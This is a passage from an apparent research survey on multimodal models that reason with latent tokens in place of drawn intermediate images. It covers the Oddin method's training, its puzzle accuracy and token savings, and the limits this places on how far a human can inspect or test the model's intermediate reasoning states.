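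Giving token accuracy more weight in the second stage of training brought the tokens closer to the correct ones but didn't reliably improve the answers. On unfamiliar shapes, the model did best with only four tokens per state.

Ko, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Oddin*, go further and train the tokens without showing the model any correct intermediate images. They collected 17,051 successful traces from SenseNova-U1.5, a newer version of the model that Xu and colleagues studied, and replaced each intermediate drawing with a short block of tokens. Training then adjusted these tokens until the model could reproduce the remaining text and the final picture, so the tokens can contain any information that helps the model do this.

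On seven visual puzzles with 100 problems each, the new model averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for SenseNova-U1.5 when it drew its intermediate states and 39% when it used text alone. The new model also generated 84% fewer tokens. But it had extra training on these puzzles and the original SenseNova-U1.5 didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the drawings.

A reader can still inspect the text, the final picture and maps of the tokens' attention. In one printed example, the model has to connect numbered dots, and at each step the attention gathers around the newly connected dot. This suggests that the tokens relate to the right part of the picture, but it doesn't show whether the model has joined the right dots so far. Connecting dots was also the only task on which the new model did worse than with drawings, at 49% compared with 63%. Ko and colleagues think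 the tokens lack precise spatial information.

A reader of such a trace can't notice that a view needed mirroring or that a drawing contradicts the sentence beside it. An experimenter could still test Zha and colleagues' model, because its tokens have the same form as the output of its image encoder. Encoding a picture of a different rotation would give a valid substitute, and the test would be whether the answer changes to match. Oddin's tokens don't correspond to any picture, so there is no obvious way to construct a false but valid state, or to say what a true one would be.
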